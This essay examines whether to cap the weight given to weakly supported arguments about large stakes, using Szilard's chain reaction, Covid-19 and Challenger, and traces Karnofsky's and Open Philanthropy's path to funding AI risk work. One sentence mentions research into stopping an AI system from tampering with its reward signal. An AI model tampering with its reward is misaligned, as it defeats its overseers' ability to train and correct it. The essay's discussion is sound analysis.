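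Campaigns to slow AI down could have the largest effect, as Tsimerman thinks, but the evidence for them is the weakest. They are also harder to justify if only living people count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligent AI might cure. If it cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, remaining life expectancy would rise from about 40 years to about 1,400. In Bostrom's simplest model, the only choice is to launch such an AI immediately or never, and launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

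In practice, people can wait for safer systems, and in Bostrom's more detailed models a delay of up to a few years is often best when the initial risk is high. If superintelligence would have prevented all 62 million deaths in a year, a year's delay has to lower the risk of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point to save more people than it loses. If superintelligence would have prevented only a tenth of those deaths, a reduction of less than a tenth of a point is enough. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, or how much safer a year would make the technology. In a forum discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people as a complete view of ethics. Anyone who gives some weight to later generations has reason to accept a longer delay.

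## When a cap hides a real danger

A cap on the weight of weakly supported arguments will sometimes lead people to underrate a true warning, because the first evidence of a new danger is usually weak. How much that matters depends on the harm that results from missed warnings and on the resources people would otherwise spend on false alarms.

### Rare mistakes about large stakes

In the comments on GiveWell's post, Wiblin raised a broader worry that included the example of the larger universe. In that example, the stakes of leaving Earth rise by a factor of 10^22, but the capped ranking of the two charities doesn't change.

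From this, Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinking should improve a typical decision, because a single bad step can no longer ruin it. But when it fails, it gives too little weight to something that mattered far more than everything else. People would then make fewer mistakes, but make them where the stakes are highest, and could do worse on average. Wiblin still wanted people to use cluster thinking, since he thought that anyone who relied only on sequence thinking would be vulnerable to Pascal's mugger, but he wanted them to use more sequence thinking than Karnofsky recommended.

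Karnofsky replied the same day, 13 June 2014, that he didn't think cluster thinking trades a better typical result for a worse average. He had chosen examples, like the drunk who calculates that he should jump, in which following the calculation is plainly irrational, not merely wrong most of the time. He also thought that people would be less likely to neglect large stakes if some of them explored important-looking problems and strengthened the case for those problems.

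His examples show that people can do badly on average without a cap, but they don't show which true arguments a cap would wrongly limit. On that point, Wiblin seems to be right almost by definition. An argument that claims small stakes never reaches the cap, so any true argument the cap limits must claim large stakes.

Two days later Beckstead described a case closer to an industrial accident. Someone can imagine how an action could cause a nuclear meltdown, but refusing to do it would be weird, rude and against company policy. Those three objections are certain and the meltdown is speculative, so a person following a rule that counted only certainty would go ahead. Karnofsky answered with his three-level rule, under which rudeness counts for little even when it is certain.

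Suppose each trivial objection is worth 0.1 points and a speculative argument can be worth at most 1. The meltdown argument then outweighs the three objections by 1 to 0.3. But if refusing meant closing the power station for a month, and that counted for 10 points against refusing, the meltdown argument would lose even if the fault were real. A cap therefore lets a weak warning justify only responses with small drawbacks.

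### A hundred strange warnings

Suppose people hear 100 strange warnings, of which one is true, and can't tell which. Heeding a warning costs $1 and prevents all the harm if the warning is true, so heeding all of them costs $100. A cap that blocks every response is wrong about one warning in 100, however large the harm. Compared with heeding every warning, the cap leaves people $900 worse off if the true warning's harm is $1,000, but $50 better off if the harm is $50.

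In general, heeding a warning is worthwhile if

frequency of true warnings × harm prevented > cost of heeding

To tell which case they are in, people therefore need to know how often similar warnings are true, how bad the harm would be, how much of it a response would prevent and what the response would cost. If a response would prevent only half the harm, for example, the harm must be 200 rather than 100 for heeding every warning to break even.

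The frequency of true warnings is especially hard to establish. With a harm of 1,000, heeding a warning is worthwhile if more than one warning in 1,000 is true, and a run of 100 false alarms is far too short to rule that out. Even if 3 percent of warnings were true, 100 in a row would be false about 5 percent of the time. Showing with similar confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 are true would take a record of about 3,000 false alarms and no true ones.

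This is also an ordinary expected value calculation, so a mugger can exploit it by claiming a harm of 10^20. People can use it safely only if they judge the size of the harm from their own evidence.

Their third option is to check each warning before deciding. Suppose a check costs 0.1 and wrongly confirms 5 percent of false warnings. The table gives each policy's average total cost, including the harm from true warnings that the check misses.

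| Harm if nobody heeds the true warning | Heed all | Ignore all | Check first, missing 1 true warning in 10 | Check first, missing 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 21 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 116 | 26 |

Larger stakes call for more reliable checks. Even the worse check is well worth using when the harm is 50, but when the harm is 1,000, it leads to greater losses than heeding every warning, because people who trust a false all-clear leave themselves exposed.

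### Szilard's chain reaction

In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed hopes of industrial power from the atom as "moonshine". Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, describes reading about the speech in London. It later occurred to him that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He was convinced that such a reaction could cause violent explosions.

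The idea deserved a low cap at that stage. Szilard didn't know which element would work, and he couldn't interest other physicists. His first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He wanted about £2,000 to test all 92 elements, and the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise the money. That cap would have allowed a search on that scale. The search would have included uranium and might have brought the discovery forward by years, though with Hitler already in power, that could have been disastrous too.

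In December 1938, after experiments on indium had also led nowhere, Szilard gave up and asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his secret patent. Within weeks he heard that Otto Hahn had found that uranium splits in two when it absorbs a neutron. Szilard expected the fragments to release more neutrons, and he wanted to keep this from the Germans. Enrico Fermi responded, "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him to explain, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if it means we may die of it.

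Szilard first asked wealthy friends for money to test the idea, but they wanted to know how sure he was that it would work. A less wealthy friend lent him $2,000. He rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in an afternoon. Even a very low cap would allow an experiment this cheap. At Fermi's 10 percent, finding one real danger would take ten such experiments on average and cost $20,000.

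Secrecy was a bigger request, because physicists in three countries would have to hold back their results. Fermi went along with a delay until Frédéric Joliot's group in France published a similar finding, and then thought secrecy made no sense. The head of the Columbia physics department then decided to publish, partly because Rabi wrongly believed the news had already spread. A few weeks' delay was easy to justify even on weak evidence, since physicists can end a delay at any time but can't take back a publication. Ending open publication permanently would have needed a stronger case.

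Government support also grew in steps. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history page, President Roosevelt received Albert Einstein's letter about the bomb on 11 October 1939. A uranium committee met ten days later, and limited funding followed.

Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. The idea of caution doesn't itself favour Fermi's version, but regression to normality does.

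Yudkowsky argues in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* that Fermi's 10 percent estimate for a chain reaction was too low, because nothing in known physics made one unlikely. He also suspects that Fermi would have said 1 percent if he had foreseen Rabi's answer, though Yudkowsky allows that this guess about Fermi's motives may be unkind. The point about physics is stronger, but it is easier to make now than before anyone had measured how many neutrons uranium releases.

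Yudkowsky also proposes that we discard any rule about high-stakes claims if following it would doom the planet whenever a danger was real. A cap that reduces weak arguments to nothing fails this test, but a cap that leaves them enough weight to justify an afternoon's experiment can pass. However, the test only detects rules that ignore real dangers. A rule of heeding every warning would also pass, even though everyone who followed it would give the mugger money. Yudkowsky doesn't want that rule either, and points out that people who panic over every 0.01 percent chance will have no time left for the larger ones.

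### The bomb and the atmosphere

In 1942, physicists asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They had no evidence that it would, but they couldn't yet rule it out. Investigating took some physicists' time, while acting on the fear immediately would have meant abandoning the bomb during a war in which they believed Germany might be building one. Under a cap, the fear carries enough weight to justify the calculations but not enough to stop the project. The physicists could wait for the answer because any danger would begin only with the first explosion, three years later.

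A limit strict enough to rule out the mugger therefore needn't have ruled out their concern, as long as it gave weak arguments some weight. The case would have been harder if the calculations had been inconclusive. The fear would still have had little support, but so would the belief that the test was safe, and a mistake would have been irreversible. Capping only the alarming argument would then have let the test go ahead by default. Homeland Security Newswire praises the scientists for investigating until the evidence "could bear the weight of the decision". By that standard, the people who want to set off the bomb have to show that it is safe.

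### February 2020

On 20 February 2020, a group of superforecasters gave only a 3 percent chance that the world would have more than 200,000 coronavirus cases a month later, which it did. The American stock market had reached a record high eight days before the forecast. Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) concludes that the pandemic was hard to predict, but that people who thought it unlikely should still have prepared. A 10 or 20 percent chance of catastrophe would have justified quarantine and social distancing. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote on 6 February that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but possible, and advised readers to stock up on food and supplies. Her advice was good even though the outcome she called unlikely happened.

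This warning had much better support than Szilard's did in 1933. Epidemics were familiar, and Wuhan was already in lockdown. Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, finds in *Module 2 Report* that all four UK governments knew of a reasonable worst case in which up to 80 percent of the population caught the virus. Yet she calls February 2020 "a lost month". Anyone judging the warning's robustness fairly would have set the cap quite high. The governments relied instead on assurances that the country was well prepared, which turned out to have much weaker support than the warning.

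Testing was the obvious cheap way to investigate. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that limited testing and poor surveillance hid how far the virus had spread, and that by 13 March the true number of cases was clearly several times higher than earlier estimates. The governments were in effect using the worse check in the table when the harm was large.

A cap would sensibly have prevented a national lockdown at the start of February, but less disruptive measures were available. On 16 March the UK government advised self-isolation, household quarantine and social distancing. Hallett concludes that the mandatory lockdown of 23 March might have been shorter or unnecessary if these restrictions had come sooner. She also cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier reduces deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000.

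She has the benefit of hindsight, and 23,000 is a model's estimate, not a count. But epidemics show how a cap can go wrong over time. If infections double every three and a half days, a government that waits three weeks for better evidence will face 64 times as many infections. If it refuses moderately disruptive measures early on, it can be left with only very disruptive ones. International rules had a similar fault. An independent panel quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* found that they "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action".

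### Alarms that came to nothing

*Lessons from covid predictions* recounts a forecast from around January 2020 that the coronavirus would level off before going global, because swine flu, SARS, Ebola and Zika had all fizzled out. Four cases are a very short record. Even if one in four such scares became a global disaster, four in a row would fizzle out 32 percent of the time.

Some of those scares may have faded because people responded to them. In 2014 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned about Ebola, quoting an official US projection of up to a million cases by the end of the year. There were only about 30,000, and the epidemic stayed largely within three West African countries. But Slate Star Codex points out that warnings like hers could have helped contain the disease. If so, counting this as a false alarm makes warnings look less reliable and responses more wasteful than they were.

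A cap would have caused little trouble in the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Ebola was known to be deadly and was already spreading, so the evidence easily justified tracing contacts and sending medical teams, but not shutting down travel worldwide based on one projection.

Ehrlich's 1968 forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve was a clearer failure. A government that capped the weight it gave the forecast could still have paid for crop research and grain reserves, which are useful even without a famine. The cap would have protected people from harsher responses, such as compulsory limits on births, which would have done lasting damage whether or not the forecast came true.

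### Remembered and forgotten warnings

These cases can show how a cap would have worked, but not how often it would have failed, because people are more likely to remember warnings that proved right. Szilard is famous because uranium does sustain a chain reaction. If he had spent the rest of his life on beryllium, which doesn't, few people would read his memoirs. In 1932 he had read H. G. Wells's 1913 novel *The World Set Free*, which placed the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933. This was only slightly early, as Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie announced the discovery in January 1934. But the novel also predicted a world war with atomic bombs in 1956, which didn't happen.

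Stories about who foresaw a danger also become exaggerated as people retell them. People often credit members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, with spotting Covid-19 early. *Did LessWrong call Covid-19 early?* calls this a myth, because shops in several North American cities began running out of masks in January 2020, well before the oldest forum post on the subject that a search found.

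A fair estimate of how often strange warnings come true would need a list compiled before the outcomes were known, including warnings now forgotten. A few famous cases can't replace that list, whichever side they favour.

### Why new technologies are difficult for caps

Expert opinion, track records and conventional wisdom can each add something to an estimate of a familiar danger, but with a new technology they may all point towards safety for the same reason, that nothing has gone wrong yet. In 1933 Szilard had one line of reasoning to suggest that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Rutherford's opinion, the fact that nobody had ever produced one and the ordinary view that such things belonged in novels all counted against him. Anyone who treated these as three independent objections would have been too confident that he was wrong.

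A better approach is to ask what people would have seen by now if the danger were real. Yudkowsky makes this point about Fermi, noting that nobody would have expected earlier experiments to reveal a chain reaction even if one was possible. Suppose a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real and, if real, had only a 5 percent chance of causing a visible accident so far. The lack of an accident lowers the 10 percent to about 9.5 percent. If a real danger had a 90 percent chance of causing a visible accident by now, the lack of one would lower the 10 percent to about 1 percent.

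Expert agreement also tends to come late. Karnofsky values expert opinion partly because it often predicts where arguments he hasn't thought of yet will point. He compares someone new to a subject to an amateur stock trader, who should assume that a clever idea is worthless because more skilled people have already studied the market. This is good advice about malaria or the price of Apple shares, but it is weaker in a field so new that hardly anyone has studied the question, because an outsider may be relying on experts who have barely started.

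Regression to normality adds to the problem because it makes carrying on seem like the safe choice. When companies are introducing a technology that has never existed before, carrying on is a large change, but it looks normal because companies release new products all the time. Delaying a release looks strange, even though it changes the world less.

### Price and Kent on the burden of proof

Price (2023) defends the opposite instinct in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, arguing that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher who helped to run two Cambridge centres that study such risks, was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. He argues that someone who wants to set aside an existential risk needs a much stronger case than someone who wants to investigate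 it. He compares this to emergency rooms, which treat many people who aren't having a heart attack to avoid missing one who is. Criminal courts also place a heavier burden of proof on one side, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' rubber seals, had predicted such a disaster six months earlier. On the eve of the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they advised a delay. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management was aiming for a risk of one in 100,000 per flight, while its own engineers put the risk at about one in 100. A cap would not have stopped NASA from acting on this warning, because the engineers had designed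 the system and had data on it. The precaution they asked for, waiting for warmer weather, was also easy to take.

Price accepts that AI is different, since nobody has yet built the systems people fear most. He still suggests that the acceptable risk should be no higher than in commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. This is the weakest part of his argument. Airlines can show that they meet this standard because they fly about 100,000 times a day, but no developer could show the same for a system that doesn't exist. Requiring developers to meet it before they build the system would amount to a ban, though it is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to investigate the danger, because investigating takes few resources.

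The slogan leaves out the burden of responding, which matters in the case of the 100 warnings. The minimum probability that justifies a response is its burden divided by the harm it would prevent, so it falls as the harm grows but rises with the burden. If the harm is 1,000, the minimum is one in 1,000 for a response with a burden of 1, and one in ten for a response with a burden of 100.

Price also sees that his rule is open to Pascal's mugging, because someone can lower the threshold for attention by claiming higher stakes. He replies that decision-makers should consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. This has much of the effect of a cap, because high stakes can't earn attention without some support. He also gives the familiar reply that the probabilities people assign to an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

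Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, recalls a dispute from around 2000 about proving that particle colliders were safe. Physicists were considering whether colliders might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that could set off a runaway reaction and destroy the Earth. One risk assessment put the probability at no more than two in 100,000. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected that this bound allowed for about 100,000 expected deaths among people then alive, and something like 10^13 if future people count.

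The figure of two in 100,000 was an upper limit on the risk, which may have been zero. Kent's sum shows that the assessment had not proved the experiment safe, but it doesn't show that the experiment would have killed 100,000 people on average.

He is also wary of Pascal's mugging. Before letting a huge expected loss sway them, he says, people need at least a lower limit on its probability, an upper limit on its impact and a search for other dangers with an equal or larger expected loss. The strangelets would probably have failed the first check, since nobody had shown that their probability was above zero. This is consistent with his complaint about the colliders, because what people should show depends on what they want to do. Those who want to run a risky experiment, such as an AI company about to release a powerful model, should give an upper limit to show that the danger is low enough,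 while those who want money to fight a danger, such as a charity raising funds, should give a lower limit to show that it is high enough.

Kent's own proposal puts him in the second position too. He thinks that physics beyond quantum theory might one day make computers far more powerful and transform AI, and that people should discover this physics before AI systems do. He gives one route to such computers a 1 percent chance of working in the medium term. He says that even a chance 1,000 times smaller would justify research, unless worries about Pascal's mugging greatly reduce the weight of the stake. At one in 100,000, his argument depends heavily on how large the stake is, so a cap should give the argument little weight. But Kent mostly wants researchers to examine how plausible each step of his argument is, and a little weight is enough to justify that.

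### Telling a cap from a dismissal

Someone who gives a warning little weight should be able to say what evidence would raise that weight, and be willing to pay for a cheap attempt to get it. Karnofsky expects cluster thinking to encourage this. It gives advocates who have to persuade cluster thinkers a reason to investigate further, and it makes decisions between uncertain options look close enough for new information to change them. Beckstead added that when two serious perspectives disagree, there is often something important to learn about one of them. Szilard's wealthy friends made the mistake of asking how sure he was before they would pay for the experiment that could have shown whether he was right.

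A cap also needs a review date, set before the danger outgrows the available responses or somebody takes an irreversible step. In 1942 the review had to happen within three years, and in February 2020 within days. Reassurances need the same cap and review date as warnings, or a weak argument for safety will win because nobody has examined it.

Price counts it as a danger sign when people disrespect a messenger because they dislike the message. The *Nature* editorial suggested that talk of all-powerful AI helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Even if it does, the danger could still be real. The mugger's motives matter because Pascal's only evidence is the mugger's word. When other people can check the evidence, they should set the cap by what they find.

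## What Karnofsky did about AI risk

Karnofsky first met people who worried about AI in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. He later rejected both the Pascalian argument for work on AI risk and the best-known charity doing that work. In 2016 he made AI risk a priority for the foundation that grew out of GiveWell. He wrote down his reasons at most of these steps, so his record is a practical test of limiting the weight of any single argument.

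### Two rejections

In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote on the GiveWell blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. He didn't think the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) was a strong choice for donors, but he was open to changing his mind.

The 2011 post that introduced his Bayesian model was partly a reply to donors. Many had told GiveWell that charities trying to prevent human extinction must be the best, because "any imaginable probability of success" would give them the highest expected value. Karnofsky rejected this argument, partly because he thought relying on such estimates created bad incentives. If donors choose the charity with the highest estimate, however rough, charities do best by naming a vast goal and hiding any details that might lower the figure.

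In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong. He discussed Pascal's mugging in only a few paragraphs and mostly argued that the Institute was wrong about AI. The Institute wanted to work out how to give an extremely powerful AI goals in harmony with human ones. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from such an AI above 90 percent, even if 100 experts had checked the argument that it was safe, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

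Karnofsky thought it safer to build "tools" than "agents". Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver to decide. An agent would act on the result itself. Karnofsky also thought it more than 90 percent likely that the Institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out not to matter. If the Institute's work affected the risk of extinction at all, he expected it to increase the risk.

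He had doubts about the organisation too. It had few impressive endorsements, and in 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

The cap had little to do with this rejection, since nobody should fund a charity they expect to make extinction more likely. Karnofsky still called reducing catastrophic risks fairly promising, and suggested that donors committed to that cause save their money for better organisations.

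Karnofsky was surprisingly confident in giving two 90 percent figures for someone so wary of speculation, and he admitted he had no tight argument for the first. His doubts about designing an AI's goals in advance have held up fairly well, because companies now shape a model's behaviour mainly through training. But he also expected AI to work as a tool by default, and companies now build and sell agents.

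### What the experts' silence meant

*Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarises how Karnofsky's views changed, and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* gives the full account. The most important change concerned the lack of support from computer scientists. Until 2012 he assumed that every important topic had experts, and that they probably had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish.

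Silence of this kind is evidence only if experts have examined the argument. Suppose they have, and would stay silent 90 percent of the time if it were bad but only 30 percent if it were good. Someone who started at even odds should then lower the probability that the argument is good to 25 percent. If the experts have never looked at it, they will be silent either way, and the probability should stay at 50 percent.

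Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and had no concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. His team began a brief investigation in January 2014. By June his best guess was that researchers were neglecting useful work. In his post on cluster thinking that month, he admitted that he had underrated the research behind some views on global catastrophic risks.

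Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of very capable AI. Karnofsky thought it made much the same case as the Singularity Institute, only more carefully, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. But it got a lot of favourable attention, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky didn't see any AI researcher make his argument about tools. After a conference in early 2015, he decided that there were no strong hidden counterarguments, and that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

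This made the case for AI risk more robust, but mainly by removing an objection. Finding that experts have no good reply to an argument is weaker evidence than observing a dangerous AI system. Karnofsky also had a technical reason. He thought progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools.

He had also come to trust the people making the argument. Shulman's reasoning impressed him, and he learned that key staff at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute seldom relied on Pascalian arguments. They expected to defend probabilities of at least 1 or 10 percent for their main scenarios. Karnofsky himself gave little extra weight to extinction. In a January 2014 conversation (Open Philanthropy, 2014), he said that the distinction between extinction and other global catastrophes was "just not a big deal", because nobody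 can predict the long-term effects of either.

Karnofsky acknowledged that his growing respect for the effective altruism community and his growing concern about AI risk had reinforced each other. He respected the community more partly because it had noticed AI risk early, and he took AI risk more seriously partly because he respected the community. Someone adding up his reasons should therefore not count both in full.

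### The decision of 2016

In May 2016, Karnofsky defined transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He then explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why the foundation was making the risks from advanced AI a priority. He thought transformative AI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. He called this estimate moderately robust, and the claim that the chance was at least 1 percent highly robust.

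Giving two figures is a good way to apply a cap, because it shows which claim can bear more weight. But both figures are for the arrival of transformative AI, and Karnofsky gave no number for a catastrophic accident. His rough impression was that one wasn't very likely, but he had met people with very different opinions.

One of his reasons was that he thought the stakes were far higher than in the foundation's work on US policy, enough to more than make up for a 10 percent chance of mattering within 20 years. Another was that few funders supported work on AI risk and few mainstream AI researchers took part in it. His biggest doubt had been whether anyone could do useful work so early. He now thought they could, for example by looking for ways to stop an AI system from tampering with its reward signal.

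Karnofsky mainly committed senior staff time, and planned to review the decision after about a year. The foundation had also asked to speak to 35 AI researchers, making a particular effort to reach sceptics, and had spoken to 25. It found fewer strong sceptics than it expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been sceptical declined. Most of the researchers hadn't thought much about the risks, so their general support was weak evidence of danger, but it did suggest that the field had no decisive objection.

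### Whether the cap delayed him

Karnofsky decided to make AI risk a priority nine years after he first met these people, and he wrote that he hoped to recognise the next such cause faster. He would spend more time investigating strange ideas and need less proof that experts had ignored an idea rather than refuted it.

A cap on weak arguments was probably not the main cause of the delay. Karnofsky had given too much weight to the experts' silence, a reason for scepticism that he had hardly checked. If he had limited the weight of that silence as strictly as he limited the case for AI risk, he might have started asking researchers about the risk sooner. He had consulted friends in technical fields before 2012, but they often found his idea of AI as a tool intuitive, which made him more confident in it.

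Karnofsky didn't think he could easily have changed his mind earlier, because he had needed new evidence. That is partly right. Nobody in 2012 could have observed how *Superintelligence* would be received, but he could have interviewed AI researchers then.

The timing of his commitments is better evidence that the cap guided him. Advocates were already claiming in 2007 that the stakes were enormous, so he would have acted then if the size of the stakes had been enough to persuade him. Instead, his commitments grew as he learned more. He began with a brief investigation in 2014, helped fund research grants chosen by outside experts in 2015, and committed senior staff in 2016.

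The last step is also the best evidence that he set the cap aside. He wrote that the foundation worked within an expected-value framework and looked for unlikely successes that would have very large effects. He let a large stake make up for a low probability, as the sequence thinker did when choosing the space charity. His three-level rule allows this when an argument is at least moderately robust. He had claimed moderate robustness for the arrival of transformative AI, but not for the chance that it would cause a catastrophe.

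He had also relaxed his regression to normality. He now took simple, logical arguments with strange conclusions seriously until somebody found a flaw in them. One reason was the record of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who used such arguments to support equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery. Karnofsky still wanted to investigate an idea thoroughly before betting on it.

In 2012 Karnofsky counted the lack of expert interest against the cause, but in 2016 he counted it in favour, as a sign that the cause was neglected. These judgments are consistent because the first was about whether the danger was real and the second was about whether more money would help. But neglect counts in favour only if the experts haven't rejected the idea for good reasons, which is why his inquiries between 2013 and 2016 were important.

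Karnofsky's history disproves the claim that anyone who caps the weight of weak arguments must dismiss AI risk. It doesn't show that he was right about AI, or that a cap usually leads to good decisions. To test whether a cap does, somebody would have to compare many donors who use one with many who don't, and know which dangers turned out to be real.

The reasons people give for changing their minds may also be incomplete. Karnofsky was sharing a house with Beckstead by 2016, and thought his changing social circle had played a minor part in changing his mind. He left the foundation in April 2024 and in 2025 joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president, so he now has a personal interest in how people judge AI companies.

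### Dividing a budget among worldviews

Even with a cap on the weight of any single argument, a donor making a single choice can still give all the money to one cause. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky described another safeguard for large funders, which is to put substantial resources behind each worldview they find highly plausible. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving.

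His example compares bednets with campaigns against cages for hens. GiveWell estimated that bednets could save a year of human life for about $100. Karnofsky's foundation estimated that $1 spent on the campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages. If each hen gains two years of life that are 25 percent better, $1 buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, or 10,000 times as many years as $1 spent on bednets. Someone who thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that hens matter as much as people would still find the campaigns 1,000 times better, while someone certain that hens don't matter would give the campaigns nothing.

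Karnofsky's first argument for dividing the money is that returns diminish. Suppose a foundation can choose among ten worldviews, and giving ten times as much to one achieves only twice as much good. In the table, one unit is the good that a tenth of the budget does under an ordinary worldview. The first row is Karnofsky's example, and the other rows change only how good the best worldview looks.

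| Value of the best worldview compared with each of the others | All the money on the best | Equal split among the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 10 | 14 |
| 9 times | 18 | 18 |
| 100 times | 200 | 109 |
| 10^20 times | 2 × 10^20 | About 10^20 |

Splitting the money is better only when the best worldview looks less than nine times as good as the others, so diminishing returns alone can't justify a split when one worldview's stakes are astronomical. Karnofsky accepted that the argument from diminishing returns works only if the worldviews have similar expected value, and he relied on something like cluster thinking to treat them as similar. His case for dividing the budget therefore already includes a kind of cap on the weight of any single argument.

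The case for splitting is stronger if the estimates of each worldview's value might be wrong. Suppose the best of ten worldviews looks five times as good as each of the others, but one of the ten, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. An equal split then achieves about 1,011 units, while backing the apparent best achieves 208 on average.

Karnofsky's second argument doesn't require anyone to compare the value of the worldviews. He imagines people with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich. They might all agree that whoever becomes rich should put some money into the others' causes. With the same diminishing returns, the rich person loses at most half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, and the others gain a great deal.

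This differs from a cap. Suppose a foundation has $10 million, a robust case for bednets worth 5 points and a shaky case for AI safety capped at 3. If it funds only the highest-scoring option, bednets get all the money, but AI safety could get all of it if new evidence raised the cap to 6. A foundation that diversifies might instead set aside $7 million for helping people now and $3 million for preventing catastrophes. AI safety would compete for the $3 million without having to outscore bednets. If someone claimed that the stakes were 1,000 times larger, the foundation would not have to give AI safety more money under either method.

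A critic could still object that nothing limits Pascalian reasoning within the $3 million. The foundation also has to decide which worldviews get a share, or the mugger could ask for one. Karnofsky excludes the mugger by requiring that a worldview be highly plausible. Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, later suggested setting the shares partly by the total value at stake in each worldview. Large stakes could then greatly increase a worldview's share, unless the foundation capped that increase.

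Karnofsky didn't recommend diversification for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year. A donor that small is unlikely to run out of good opportunities within one cause.

### Where the money goes now

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion that year, an increase of more than 50 percent. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the figures for two of its causes:

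| Cause | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, including security and building the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

AI safety therefore received about a third of the money in 2025, up from roughly a quarter in 2024. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to it, slightly more than in all of 2025. If AI work receives $1 billion this year, its share will exceed a third unless total giving approaches $3 billion. For comparison, GiveWell reports that Coefficient Giving has set aside $175 million in 2026 for opportunities GiveWell recommends.

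These shares don't directly measure how plausible the foundation finds each worldview. More than $200 million of the 2025 total came from donors other than Good Ventures, its largest funder, and those donors have their own preferences. Staff time also limits how much the foundation can give to each cause.

The foundation's leaders say they are giving more to AI safety because transformative AI may arrive sooner than they expected and because they are finding more work worth funding. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the 2025 letter that he at first doubted AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. Each year he half expected AI progress to slow down, but it didn't. This continued progress is more direct evidence than the experts' silence, though it concerns the speed of AI progress and not the chance of catastrophe.

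In 2016 Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a cause like AI risk, and that ten times as much might do only twice as much good. Coefficient Giving is now on track to give AI safety well over ten times the smaller amount. If his estimate still holds, much of the extra money would do more good elsewhere. But if the field can now use $1 billion well, diminishing returns are a weaker reason to limit AI's share of the foundation's funding.
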